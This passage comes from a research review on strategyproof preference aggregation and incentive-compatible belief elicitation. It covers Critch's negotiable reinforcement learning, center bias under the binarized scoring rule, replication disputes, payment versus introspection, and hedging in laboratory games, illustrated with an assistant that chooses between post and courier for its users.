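This is consistent with the findings of Kleine Buening and colleagues, because the methods they showed could be manipulated weigh how strongly each labeler feels, whereas pooled training counts choices. Strength still matters in pooled training if choices are noisy. A labeler who would honestly pick A 60% of the time can pull the model further toward A by picking it every time.

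Random dictatorship ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a large majority mildly prefers one thing and a few people intensely prefer the opposite. The losses were limited in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. However, the calculations assumed those choices were honest, so they measure the welfare lost to strategyproofness but not how much lying it prevents.

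### Relying on doubt, or on a dictator

Zhang, Parasnis and Amin (2026), in *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents*, get honest answers without payment by making respondents unsure which lie would help them. In their model, a planner sets subsidies for different kinds of research and polls one firm at a time. Firms benefit from one another's work, so whether a firm gains by overstating or understating its preference depends on its place in a network that it can't see. The planner sends the firm several summaries of the network and says that only one is genuine. The decoys are mixed so that either overstating or understating could look harmful. A firm that judges each answer by its worst possible result then stays close to the truth.

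The method depends heavily on this caution. A respondent who expects the best case overstates, and one who averages the signals understates. Even a cautious respondent will lie if the planner accepts a wide enough range of answers. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on simulated respondents. The method would stop working, as a secret decision rule would, once respondents found out which lie helps them.

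Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, prove that honesty is never worse than lying for either participant in their model. The participants are an Owner, who develops an AI, and the Public. The Owner selects some of the AI's outputs for retraining, the Public selects from what the retrained AI produces, and the cycle repeats forever. The participants' tastes never change, retraining reproduces the selected outputs perfectly, and both participants care only about what survives in the long run.

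Under these assumptions, the result is always one of the Owner's favorites, and the Public can only choose among them. Suppose the Owner is equally happy with any caution setting from 0.2 to 0.4, and the Public wants 0.9. The setting ends up at 0.4, and the Public can't raise it by claiming to want 1. Honesty is safe because the Owner is practically a dictator, the exception that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem allows. Treating the Public as one participant also leaves out conflict among users, who may still try to skew the Public's choice.

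### When people report beliefs

Taking the median gives people no reason to lie about the setting they want, but it may give them a reason to lie about a belief from which the assistant works out the setting. Suppose three users put the chance that the post will be late at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The assistant assumes that a late parcel costs everyone $60, so it books couriers for all of them if the median belief is at least 0.5. If all three answer honestly, the median is 0.3 and every parcel goes by post. But the user who believes 0.3 would lose $200 from a late parcel, so she wants the courier and can get it by saying 0.6.

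An assistant could instead average the users' beliefs and add up their values. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) derives such a rule from a set of axioms. The rule rescales everyone's utilities to the same range, so nobody can gain influence by claiming to care more about everything. But people can still exaggerate their beliefs to shift the average, and the rule sometimes rejects a plan that everyone prefers. The second problem is hard to avoid. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that a group that maximizes expected utility and always accepts unanimous preferences must adopt one member's preferences as its own, unless all members share the same beliefs or the same utilities.

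Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out which policies are efficient for people with different beliefs, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person by her own beliefs without being worse for someone else by theirs. An efficient machine judges each person's interests using that person's own beliefs. It also changes how much each person counts as it observes events:

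new weight = starting weight × probability she gave to what happened

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Splitting the cake in half gives each of them 20. If they instead bet on the color, with the robot giving Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, each expects 27.

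It is debatable whether an assistant should arrange such bets. The bet produces a total of 30 whatever the color, while splitting the cake produces 40. Alice and Bob both like the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong.

The weights can also shift quickly. Suppose the courier user says that each parcel has a 0.6 chance of being late, a colleague says 0.12, and they start with equal weights. If only one of the next ten parcels is late, the colleague's weight will be about 240 times hers. The assistant will then largely ignore her preferences because she overestimated how often parcels are late.

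This rule would reward honesty if people cared only about the logarithm of their relative weight, since it would then work like the logarithmic scoring rule, but Alice cares about how much cake she gets. Critch assumes that the parties already know each other's beliefs. If the robot has to ask, starts with equal weights and believes the answers, Alice can get better terms by understating her confidence. Suppose she says 0.5 and Bob is honest. If the cake is red, her weight is five times Bob's and she still gets all of it. If it is green, the weights are 5 to 9, close enough for the robot to split it. She now expects 29, and Bob expects 18.

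| | Bob is honest | Bob says 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| Alice says 0.5 | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

Each user does better by reporting 0.5 than by reporting honestly, whatever the other user does. If both report 0.5, the robot always splits the cake, and they lose the bet they both wanted. Critch lists honest reporting as an open problem.

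Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, found every strategyproof rule for people who report both beliefs and values, among rules that adopt a plan whenever it is everyone's favorite. Under these rules, the outcome in each state of the world must be some person's favorite, and beliefs can affect only whose favorite it is. One such rule lets Alice decide what happens if a cake is green and Bob decide what happens if it is red, but they trade if each thinks the other's color is more likely. Honest answers then lead to the trade and give each an expected payoff of 27, and neither can gain by lying.

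The swap rule uses only which color each person thinks is more likely, so it gives Alice no reason to say 0.9 rather than 0.6. It also never splits the cake, because half a cake is nobody's favorite outcome. If both were 90% sure of red, there would be no trade, and Bob would expect 27 and Alice 3. People also may not see that honesty is best for them. Panda and Pramanik add the requirement that honesty be *obviously* best, which only dictatorship meets. Honesty is obviously best if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of lying.

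### How much one answer moves the model

In the pooled training that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyze, a labeler's influence on a query equals her share of the labels for it. The courier user who believes 0.6 would lose $80 from a late parcel and is tempted to say 0.12. If lying changes her chance of getting the courier only by her share of the labels, both her gain from lying and the quadratic payment needed to deter her shrink in proportion to that share.

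| People with equal shares | Her expected gain from the lie | Payment must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18 | about $78 |
| 10 | $1.80 | about $7.80 |
| 2,387 | 0.75 cents | about 3.3 cents |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0018 cents | about 0.008 cents |

The third row uses the number of annotators in the language-model data that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied. One person among a million has almost nothing to gain from either lying or answering carefully. The table also counts only her own parcels. If she wants to change what the model does for everyone, having more users dilutes her influence but also means that any change would affect more people.

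The risk is greater when only a few people supply the data. A company that fine-tunes a model on feedback from ten employees gives each of them a tenth of the influence. Even in a huge dataset, only a few people may have labeled a particular topic. If 40 labelers compared answers about postal delays, ten of them acting together would have a quarter of the influence on that topic. A system that estimates how strongly people feel may also give one labeler far more than her share of influence, as the example with the irrelevant feature showed.

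A median stops groups from gaining by exaggeration, because people already above it can't raise it by answering even higher. It offers less protection against fake accounts. If a million honest answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, adding 10,000 fake answers of 1 raises both the average and the median from 0.5 to about 0.505.

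## Laboratory tests of honesty under complex payment rules

The binarized scoring rule gives people the best chance of winning a prize if they report their beliefs honestly. But Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* that people who could see exactly how the rule paid misreported nearly twice as often as people who couldn't.

Danz and colleagues argue that a payment rule needs behavioral incentive compatibility, meaning that real people who know the incentives answer honestly. They propose two tests that a good rule should pass easily, and the binarized rule failed both. First, telling people about the incentives should make honest answers more common. Second, if people choose directly among the payments the rule offers, without being asked about their beliefs, most should pick the one that is best in theory.

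### Misreports of a stated probability

Researchers usually can't tell whether a report is honest because they don't know what the person believes. Danz and colleagues avoided this problem by telling people the probability. Students in Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn on a screen and read the chance that a random draw would select the red one, such as 8 in 10. They then moved a slider to say how likely it was that the selected urn was red. Anyone who understood the question had no reason to believe anything other than the stated chance.

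The binarized rule determined each student's chance of winning $8. Each student answered for ten pairs of urns, with stated chances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8. The instructions told everyone that the most accurate guess would give the best chance of winning, but groups of about 60 differed in what else they learned. One group saw the chance of winning if the urn was red and the chance if it was blue, for whatever report the slider was on. Another group also had a calculator that combined the two into an overall chance. A third group saw no numbers about the payment but could ask for the details afterwards, and only one student did.

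| What participants saw | Misreports, all stated chances | When the chance was 0.5 | When it was not 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning chances for each report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Winning chances and a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| No numbers about the payment | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Most of these misreports were not accidental slider errors. In the group that saw the winning chances, the average misreport was off by about 17 percentage points, and 85% of participants misreported at least once. Practice didn't reduce misreporting, which was about as common in the tenth round as in the first. In the group that didn't see the winning chances, half the participants reported correctly in all ten rounds.

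The misreports also leaned toward the middle, which Danz and colleagues call center bias. When the stated chance was not 0.5, 28.3% of reports in the first group fell between it and 0.5, and 17.2% fell between it and the nearer end of the scale. The lean within that group is only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.058), but the difference between groups is clear, because only 5.8% of reports in the group without numbers moved toward the middle.

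Danz and colleagues use the three groups to estimate roughly why people misreported when the chance was not 0.5. They attribute 38% of the first group's misreports to the task itself, since people who saw no numbers made about that many too. The calculator removed another 25%, presumably from people who couldn't combine the two chances on their own. The other 37% came from something else about the incentives.

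In a fourth group, people started without numbers but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned. Their rate of misreporting rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two, as they found out how the rule paid. A fifth group read a short description of the procedure. The computer draws two random numbers, and a participant wins if the urn is red and the report is above the smaller number, or if the urn is blue and the report is below the larger one. Someone good at math could calculate the chances of winning from this, but the screen didn't show them. That group misreported 24.5% of the time, about as often as the group given no numbers at all.

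### Why the middle is tempting

Suppose the stated chance of red is 0.8. The binarized rule offers these chances of winning:

| Report | If red | If blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The first group saw the two middle columns but not the last one. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the chance of winning by 5 points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 points if it is blue. Because red is four times as likely, the overall chance falls by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents when the prize is $8. To someone who doesn't do that calculation, reporting 0.7 looks like a good deal. Reporting 0.9 also lowers the overall chance by one point, but it looks like a bad deal because it gives up 17 points if the urn is blue to gain 3 if it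 is red.

The trade becomes more lopsided as a belief gets closer to 0 or 1, and the data fit this pattern. Danz and colleagues estimate that reports were on average 29% of the way from the stated chance to 0.5 when that chance was 0.2 or 0.8, and 15% of the way when it was 0.3 or 0.7.

In a survey afterwards, one participant said that "leaving each chance at 75 percent was my best chance" of making money. Reporting 0.5 does guarantee a 75% chance of winning, but a participant who believes the probability is 0.8 and reports it has an 84% chance. Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain such choices, because participants' measured risk attitudes did not predict who misreported.

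For the second test, Danz and colleagues removed the question about beliefs. They asked 162 people to choose among 11 pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue ticket, whose winning chances came from the binarized rule. Participants chose once knowing that the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, and once knowing that it had a 30% chance. When the chance was 20%, 50.6% picked a pair with more equal winning chances than the best pair and 19.8% picked one with less equal chances, so at most 30% picked the best pair. When the chance was 30%, at most 43% did. These participants had less help than those in the main experiment, because nobody told them that any choice was best. But the result shows that the payments alone are enough to pull people toward the middle.

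Researchers mostly ask about beliefs that participants can't read off the screen. In the same experiment, participants also saw two balls drawn from the selected urn and gave a new probability after each. Few people can calculate these probabilities exactly, so Danz and colleagues counted how often participants answered exactly 50% when the right answer was well away from it. People who saw the winning chances did so 11.6% of the time, and people who saw no numbers did so 2.9% of the time. The bias therefore also appears on questions that aren't trivially easy.

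### How the bias can change a conclusion

Danz and colleagues also reran Niederle and Vesterlund's experiment on gender and competition, in which people choose between a piece rate and a tournament. At the end, 142 students reported how likely they thought they were to have come first, second, third or fourth in their group, with a $4 prize under the binarized rule. Only some of them saw the chances of winning the prize. All the gaps below are between women and men who performed equally well.

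| Women compared with men | Winning chances hidden | Winning chances shown |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of coming first | 15 points lower | 4 points lower |
| Entry into the tournament | 26 points lower | 36 points lower |
| Entry, among people with equal stated confidence | 15 points lower | 38 points lower |

When the winning chances are hidden, men report more confidence than women, and this accounts for over 40% of the gender gap in entry. When the chances are shown, the difference in reported confidence nearly disappears and explains none of the gap. A researcher with only the second result would conclude that women were about as confident as men and simply disliked competing. Danz and colleagues think the difference shrank because men's beliefs were further from the middle, so center bias shifted their answers more.

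The groups were small, and judging by the published standard errors, the 11-point difference between the two confidence gaps could be due to chance. However, the results in the left-hand column agree with those of the original experiment and of a later one by María Recalde and Lise Vesterlund with 263 participants. Both experiments used a simpler method, which paid people a fixed sum for guessing their own rank correctly and offered no middle option.

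An assistant could make the same mistake about its users. If their reported beliefs bunch around the middle, it will attribute differences in their choices to different losses when they really come from different beliefs. Suppose a user who sends things by courier believes that the post has a 0.1 chance of being late. If she reports that belief accurately, the assistant keeps using the courier. If her report drifts 29% of the way to 0.5, she says about 0.22, and the assistant infers that lateness would cost her only about $140. It then switches her to the post, even though she never tried to influence it.

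### Attempts to repeat the result

In a report for the Institute for Replication, which checks published findings, Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the center bias. Their *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* makes an error in the original analysis unlikely but can't show whether other people would behave the same way.

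In October 2025, a researcher in Freiberg, Germany, tried to answer this question by asking people at a conference about the UK National Lottery, whose true odds can be calculated from its rules. The registry entry, titled *Replication* (Lehmann, 2025), describes randomly varying what participants learned about the scoring rule. Lehmann planned to recruit 140 people, but the entry lists a final sample of eight, too few to settle the question, and gives no results.

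The main contrary evidence comes from *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, by P. J. Healy and John Kagel at Ohio State University. The paper compares the binarized rule, the price list and a version that gives no details of the payment. Participants answered alone and also in pairs, who had to agree on a number through a chat window. The chat lets researchers spot deliberate misreporting without knowing the true belief in advance, because partners who plan to misreport have to discuss it.

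On easy questions, most people were honest under all three. When 12 of the 20 marbles in a jar were red, 96.6% of individuals gave the right probability under the binarized rule, 91.7% under the price list and 92.1% without details. For a coin flip, the figures were 84.8%, 91.5% and 93.7%. Coders who read the chats found that 8 of the 61 pairs who used the binarized rule discussed departing from a stated belief, as did 3 of the 61 who used the price list. Healy's slides of March 2026 give lower counts.

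This evidence against center bias is weaker than it looks, because the true chances were 0.5 and 0.6, and the temptation to report toward the center is strongest near the ends of the scale. Danz and colleagues also found that at 0.5, showing the winning chances made almost no difference (24.6% misreports against 23.7%).

Healy and Kagel also ran a closer replication online, with about 100 people in each of five groups, and again did not find the effect. Healy wrote "Really don't replicate" in his slides, but in their joint talk Healy and Kagel asked listeners not to say that the original "doesn't replicate," because the two studies differed so much. The replication's participants were American adults recruited online, not students in a laboratory. They typed a number instead of moving a slider, and they saw different pictures, instructions and calculators. Healy and Kagel also rescaled the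 binarized rule so that it paid the same on average as the list. By the formula in Healy's slides, this halves what a person gains or loses by changing a report, so the tempting trade was half as large.

Healy suspects the original slider, which makes it hard to give an exact answer and changes the winning chances on the screen with every movement. The cause might be the slider combined with the constantly changing numbers, but it can't be the slider alone, because the group that saw no numbers also used it and misreported far less. If so, a screen that doesn't show people a live display of their winning chances while they answer could avoid the problem.

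Healy also makes a more theoretical defense, arguing that every smooth proper scoring rule must involve this kind of lopsided trade, so the temptation is not unique to the binarized rule. On the price list, someone who believes 0.8 and switches at 0.7 loses 2.5 points of winning chance in the likely case and gains 7.5 in the unlikely one, half the figures for the binarized rule.

The argument is correct, but it doesn't show that people will resist the temptation. Danz and colleagues found a similar effect under the older quadratic rule, where people misreported 39.2% of the time when they saw the incentives and 25.6% when they didn't. If every proper rule offers the same trade, honesty depends on whether people notice it, and the trade is harder to notice in a list of simple choices than in two winning chances shown side by side.

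The two camps give similar practical advice. Healy and Kagel would keep the price list off the answer screen, as Healy's toolbox also advises, and tell people that honesty maximizes their expected earnings. Danz and colleagues' fifth group received something close to this. But Danz and colleagues find it "jarring" to recommend incentives that work best when nobody can see them, since the point of an incentive is to give people a reason to be honest. They suggest that researchers consider asking less precise questions, such as whether a belief is above some cutoff, so that a wrong answer costs noticeably more.

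### Paying people compared with simply asking them

The Pittsburgh urn experiment let every group earn money for accuracy, so it doesn't show whether paying is better than introspection, which means asking for a belief with no payment tied to accuracy. Researchers have compared the two directly, with conflicting results.

In *Belief Elicitation: A Horse Race among Truth Serums*, Trautmann and van de Kuilen asked players of a simple two-person game what they expected the other player to do. They compared introspection, in which players weren't paid for accuracy, with five payment methods, some of which correct for people's attitudes to risk. The five methods performed alike, and introspection matched them in accuracy and in how consistent its probabilities were with one another. But the paid answers better predicted what the person giving them would do in the game.

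That last finding matters for an assistant trying to explain a user's purchase, because her answers need to match her behavior more than they need to be accurate about the world.

Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, tested 470 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A third of them received a flat 20 cents for each part of the survey. The others could win 40 cents, under either the binarized rule or a form of the price-list method in which people name the switching point directly. The workers gave probabilities for physical events such as die rolls, for whether quiz statements were true, and for whether other participants had judged those statements correctly.

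Incentive payments did not change average accuracy on the physical events, although less educated participants did better with them. On the other questions, people on the flat fee were the most likely to say exactly 50%, and people under the binarized rule were the least likely. Danz and colleagues, by contrast, found more answers of 50% when people saw the binarized rule's incentives. But Burdea and Woon, who knew of that result from an early draft, told people that honesty was best and deliberately left out most of the numbers. The two findings are compatible if the prospect of a prize makes people think harder, while seeing their chances of winning moves their answers back toward 50%.

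Twelve percent of participants failed an attention check, and on average participants answered only about half of six simple probability questions correctly. The switching-point method was especially confusing. Participants correctly answered 47% of the questions about how it worked on the first try, compared with 73% for the binarized rule, though the questions were not identical. Burdea and Woon also cite laboratory work by Ingrid Burfurd and Tom Wilkening, who found that complex payment methods make the results depend more on how well people reason about probability.

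A newer experiment is less favorable to paying. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared the same three methods on questions where the researchers supply the probabilities. Both paid methods took more time and effort than introspection and produced larger errors, and the binarized rule produced the largest. According to a summary on the research group's blog, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, people who were good with numbers made smaller errors under the switching-point method but not under the binarized rule. People who found the switching-point method hard often put in more effort and became more accurate, but this did not happen with the binarized rule.

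Surveys about the economy suggest the opposite. In *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024) modeled their questions on the New York Federal Reserve's survey of consumers. One group received a fixed $6 in two installments. Others could earn up to $10 for forecasting inflation a year ahead, and the payment halved with each percentage point of error. The researchers set the amounts so that the groups would earn about the same on average.

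Forecasts averaged 6.1% among unpaid participants and 2.7% among those who could earn money for accuracy, and the lower figure was close to what professional forecasters expected. Payment also reduced disagreement between participants by nearly a third and eliminated a gap between men's and women's forecasts. When participants then read the Federal Reserve's own projections, those who were paid moved about three times as far toward them. In a second wave, paid forecasts were also more consistent with people's spending plans. Paid participants took longer and rounded less but did not report looking up much more information, so Drobot and colleagues attribute the change mainly to attention and effort.

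Part of the drop from 6.1% to 2.7% may have come from the payment formula. The bonus halves with every point of error, so being roughly right earns little. Suppose someone gives 2% inflation a 0.6 chance and 10% inflation a 0.4 chance. The average is 5.2%, but forecasting 5.2% would earn about 80 cents on average, while forecasting 2% would earn about $6. The formula could therefore have lowered forecasts without changing beliefs, by leading people with lopsided beliefs to report the likeliest value instead of the average.

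The questions about ranges of inflation have a clearer problem. Drobot and colleagues paid participants $10 times the probability they had given to the range that turned out to be right. This linear rule rewards people for claiming certainty, so it may have contributed to the narrower spreads that Drobot and colleagues found. They acknowledge that the rule is not incentive compatible but defend it as simple enough to understand.

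Earlier surveys of this kind gave mixed results. Drobot and colleagues report that in work by Christopher Roth, Johannes Wohlfart, Peter Andre and others, payment did not change beliefs about recessions or unemployment but moved beliefs about inflation toward those of experts. Olivier Armantier and colleagues found that people's unpaid forecasts matched how they invested when money was at stake, except among the less educated.

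### When effort improves an answer

| Study | What people judged | Effect of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Trautmann and van de Kuilen | Another player's move | No more accurate, but a better guide to their own play |
| Burdea and Woon | Die rolls, quiz facts, other people's knowledge | Same average accuracy on die rolls, fewer answers of 50% elsewhere |
| Banko-Ferran and colleagues | Probabilities supplied by the researchers | Larger errors |
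| Drobot and colleagues | Next year's inflation | Much lower forecasts, closer to professionals' |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much extra thought can improve the answer. When the screen states the probability, or people can work it out from the rules of a die, more effort helps little, and a complicated payment rule adds another source of error. When the question is about inflation, a person paid a flat fee can type the first number that comes to mind, and a moment's thought can improve the answer a lot. The inflation bonus was also easy to explain.

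Healy reaches a similar view from the team experiment, where payment details seemed to distract people on easy questions and focus them on hard ones. When pairs had to work out the average result of a simple spinner, 45.7% got it wrong under the binarized rule and 17.9% when they saw no payment details. But when they had to update a probability after one draw from a jar, 59.5% got it wrong under the binarized rule and 73.1% without details. The pattern isn't consistent across all questions, and Danz and colleagues found center bias on hard updating questions too, so difficulty explains only part of the disagreement.

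The question about the post is more like the inflation question than the urn question. Nobody has told the courier user the probability, and she could improve on her first guess by thinking back over her last twenty parcels. A simple payment might well make her answer more accurate.

But the assistant already has accurate delivery records, and it doesn't know what she believed when she bought the courier. If it offers her money for an accurate probability, she may look up the records and honestly report 0.12, even though she believed 0.6 at the time. The assistant could then greatly overestimate her loss, just as if it had assumed her belief matched the records. It could reduce this risk by asking before she has a chance to look anything up, or by asking what she thought at the time, although it has no way to score an answer about a past belief.

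### Participants with nothing to gain by lying

None of these studies gave people much reason to mislead anyone. Apart from the prize, the Pittsburgh students had no stake in whether the red urn or the blue one came up, and survey respondents could not change inflation or gain anything else by predicting it. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* points out that standard payment schemes are incentive compatible only if people care about nothing but money. These experiments came close to meeting that condition. The errors people made therefore mostly reflect confusion and effort, and a low rate of misreporting does not imply that people would stay honest if a false answer got them something they wanted.

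One of Healy and Kagel's tests comes closer to that situation. They gave 60 people a version of the linear rule that paid in chances of winning a prize, without telling them which answer was best. When 12 of 20 marbles were red, honestly reporting 0.6 gave a 52% chance of winning $8 and falsely reporting 1 gave a 60% chance, so honesty cost 64 cents on average. Even so, 89.8% of individuals reported 0.6, as did all the pairs who answered this question. Only two individuals reported 1. Healy and Kagel conclude that people are not very sensitive to incentives and seem to dislike lying.

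The result is encouraging, but people had to discover the reward for lying by studying winning chances on a screen, and many probably never noticed it. One pair did notice on a different question, and when one partner pointed out that a false answer raised their chances from 52% to 60%, the other agreed at once. The courier user's reward is easier to see and much larger. If lateness would cost her $80, keeping the courier is worth $18 to her, about 28 times what the participants gave up by being honest. She can also find out which answers keep the courier by trying a few.

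## Laboratory tests of hedging

Researchers often pay people to predict an event that also affects their other earnings. For example, someone playing a game with a partner may have to say how likely the partner is to cooperate. If the experimenter pays for both the game and the prediction, the player can hedge by misstating her belief so that the payment for the prediction makes up for a bad result in the game.

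Suppose the game pays her $10 if her partner cooperates and nothing otherwise, and the experimenter also pays for her stated belief under the $10 quadratic rule. She believes the probability of cooperation is 0.6. She is risk averse, and her satisfaction is the square root of her total earnings in the session.

| Report | Total if the partner cooperates | Total if the partner defects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
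| 0.60 (honest) | $18.40 | $6.40 | $13.60 |
| 0.575 (her best report if there were no game) | $18.19 | $6.69 | $13.59 |
| 0.50 (her best report with the game) | $17.50 | $7.50 | $13.50 |

Without the game, an honest report would earn her $8.40 if her partner cooperates or $6.40 if her partner defects. An extra dollar would be worth about 15% more to her in the worse case, so she would lower her report only slightly, to about 0.575. The game raises the better amount to $18.40 and leaves the worse one at $6.40. An extra dollar is now worth about 70% more to her if her partner defects, and a lower report pays her more in that case. Reporting 0.50 lowers her average earnings by 10 cents and adds $1.10 to the worse amount.

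Hedging can move a report past 0.5, not just toward it. If she believed 0.5, she would report 0.5 without the game and about 0.41 with it. At a belief of 0.6, the effect looks like the familiar tendency to report closer to 0.5.

The methods that correct for risk aversion don't prevent hedging. With a $10 prize, the risk-averse player would report about 0.38 under both the binarized rule and the price list, because the prize is worth much less to her when she has already won $10 in the game. She would report honestly if the game also paid in chances of winning that same prize, or if she were risk neutral. The student who deliberately picks a wrong answer, by contrast, does so without being risk averse.

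### Older warnings about outside stakes

Kadane and Winkler described the general problem in 1988. They studied lotteries, scoring rules and "promissory notes", which are tickets for which a person names her price. With all three, a person's stakes in an event can change the probability she states, and the effect was especially extreme in an example with a market. The stake can also be a person's reputation, as in Edi Karni's example of a surgeon who is asked how an operation is likely to turn out.

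Karni and Zvi Safra proved in 1995 that a researcher who can't observe someone's stakes can't infer her belief from the rates at which she will trade money between outcomes. This holds even if the researcher knows how the person values money and can run several experiments. The courier purchase had the same problem, since it revealed only the product of the user's belief and her loss.

### Games in London and Copenhagen

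Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, ran the first direct test of whether people hedge. Sixty students in London played a game in which the first player could take a safe 10 points each or trust the second player. The second player could then share, giving each player 14, or take 17 and leave the first player 7. Every student chose in both roles and guessed how many of nine other students would share, earning up to 15 points for the guess under a quadratic rule.

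The researchers paid half the students for both the game and the guess. They paid the other half for only one, chosen at random, at double the rate. Hedging was possible only in the first group, where it would have shown up as more trust or as more pessimistic guesses from those who trusted.

Neither sign of hedging appeared. Sixteen of the 30 students who could hedge trusted the second player, compared with 17 of the 30 who couldn't. The two groups' average guesses were 6.13 and 6.18, respectively. Nobody mentioned hedging in the questionnaire afterwards, although eight students in the first group said they had made their guess less extreme to reduce the risk in the guess itself.

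The experiment was small. Judging by the published standard deviations, the two average guesses could have differed by about 1.1 students out of nine without the difference being statistically significant. The experiment could therefore have missed a shift like the one in the worked case, from 0.575 to 0.50, which would be about 0.7 students. The incentive to hedge was also weak, since someone with ordinary risk aversion would have gained from hedging only within a narrow range of beliefs.

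A follow-up experiment, reported in the paper's earlier version, *Belief Elicitation in Experiments* by Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008), made hedging more attractive. People could invest in one of nine fictitious stocks, each with a 51% chance of doing well, and then guessed how many of the nine would do well. Even slightly risk-averse people would have benefited from hedging, but the researchers again found no hedging.

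They then designed a game in Copenhagen to make hedging as obvious as possible. Two players each chose X or Y and earned money only if their choices differed. Each also guessed the other's choice and stated how sure they were. A fully confident guess earned 15 points if it was right and nothing if it was wrong.

| Choice and fully confident guess | Total if the other player chooses X | Total if the other player chooses Y |
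|---|---|---|
| Choose Y, guess X | 29 | 0 |
| Choose X, guess Y | 0 | 31 |
| Choose X, guess X | 15 | 16 |
| Choose Y, guess Y | 14 | 15 |

The last two rows are hedges. Choosing X and guessing X guaranteed about $18, while choosing Y and guessing X earned about $34 or nothing.

Of the 40 people paid for both tasks, 13 (32.5%) picked one of the hedges, compared with 12 of the 74 (16.2%) paid for one randomly chosen task. The difference is borderline significant (p = 0.058 on one test and 0.048 on another). It was clearer in the questionnaires, where 15 of the 40 explained how to hedge, compared with two of the 74. Eleven of the 40 both explained how to hedge and did it.

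Some people saw the opportunity to hedge and turned it down because they preferred the gamble. Others thought most people would hedge by choosing X, so they chose Y and confidently guessed X. Their guesses were honest, but the payment for guessing had changed what they expected other people to do. A researcher who looked only for hedging would miss this effect.

Whether people hedged seems to have depended more on how easily they could spot the hedge than on how much it was worth. In a variant where people guessed X or Y without saying how sure they were, the researchers added a "safe guess". Many people chose the safe guess and hedging almost disappeared, even though hedging would have paid them better. Blanco and colleagues conclude that hedging is a problem only when the opportunity is prominent and the incentive is strong.

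### Bonuses and bets in Ouagadougou

*Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010 working paper, published in a journal in 2013) found clearer effects with larger sums. The experiment took place in Burkina Faso with 301 current and former university students, who gave probabilities for 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with true chances from 3% to 90%. The quadratic rule paid up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9 or roughly a tenth of a new graduate's monthly salary.

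Two groups also received a bonus if the event happened, and two others could bet up to 2,000 francs on it. Each group had between 41 and 48 people. The curves that Armantier and Treich fitted to the answers about the simplest events imply these average reports:

| Payment | True chance 0.6 | True chance 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rule only | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| With a 2,000-franc bonus if the event happens | 0.54 | 0.69 |
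| With an 8,000-franc bonus if the event happens | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| With a bet that pays double | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| With a bet that pays four times the stake | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Quadratic rule with payments ten times larger | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Flat fee, no payment for accuracy | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The large bonus lowered reports about likely events by roughly ten percentage points, the direction hedging implies. But hedging doesn't explain the whole pattern. With the small bonus, someone who honestly reports 0.25 gets 3,750 francs whether or not the event happens. A risk-averse person should therefore report 0.25 honestly, overstate anything lower and understate anything higher. People actually switched from overstating to understating at about 0.43. With the large bonus, they should have understated every probability, but they still overstated the low ones.

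In theory, bets can do more damage than bonuses. A double-or-nothing bet lets a person give up one franc if the event fails in return for one franc if it happens. Under the quadratic rule, changing her report gives her that same rate of trade only when the report is 0.5. She should therefore express her belief through the size of her bet and report 0.5 for any belief in a middle range, so her report wouldn't show where in that range her belief lies. This is probably also why Kadane and Winkler's market example gave such extreme results.

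Real participants varied their reports less with the true chance when they had the bet than when they didn't, but they didn't settle on a single number. People who bet more on an event also tended to shade their report of it more.

Answers were least biased when participants weren't paid for accuracy, but they were noisier, with more probabilities ranked in the wrong order. Armantier and Treich suggest that researchers who can tolerate the noise might prefer not to pay. They add that outside the laboratory, stakes are often far larger than any payment for a prediction, and the person asking usually can't observe them.

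### Paying for one task at random

The standard way to prevent hedging is the method Blanco and colleagues used. In the worked case, the experimenter could double both payments and flip a coin to decide which one to make. The participant's report would then affect her earnings only if she is paid for the report, and in that case she has no game result to insure against. Her best report would again be 0.575, or 0.6 if the experimenter used the binarized rule or the price list for the belief question.

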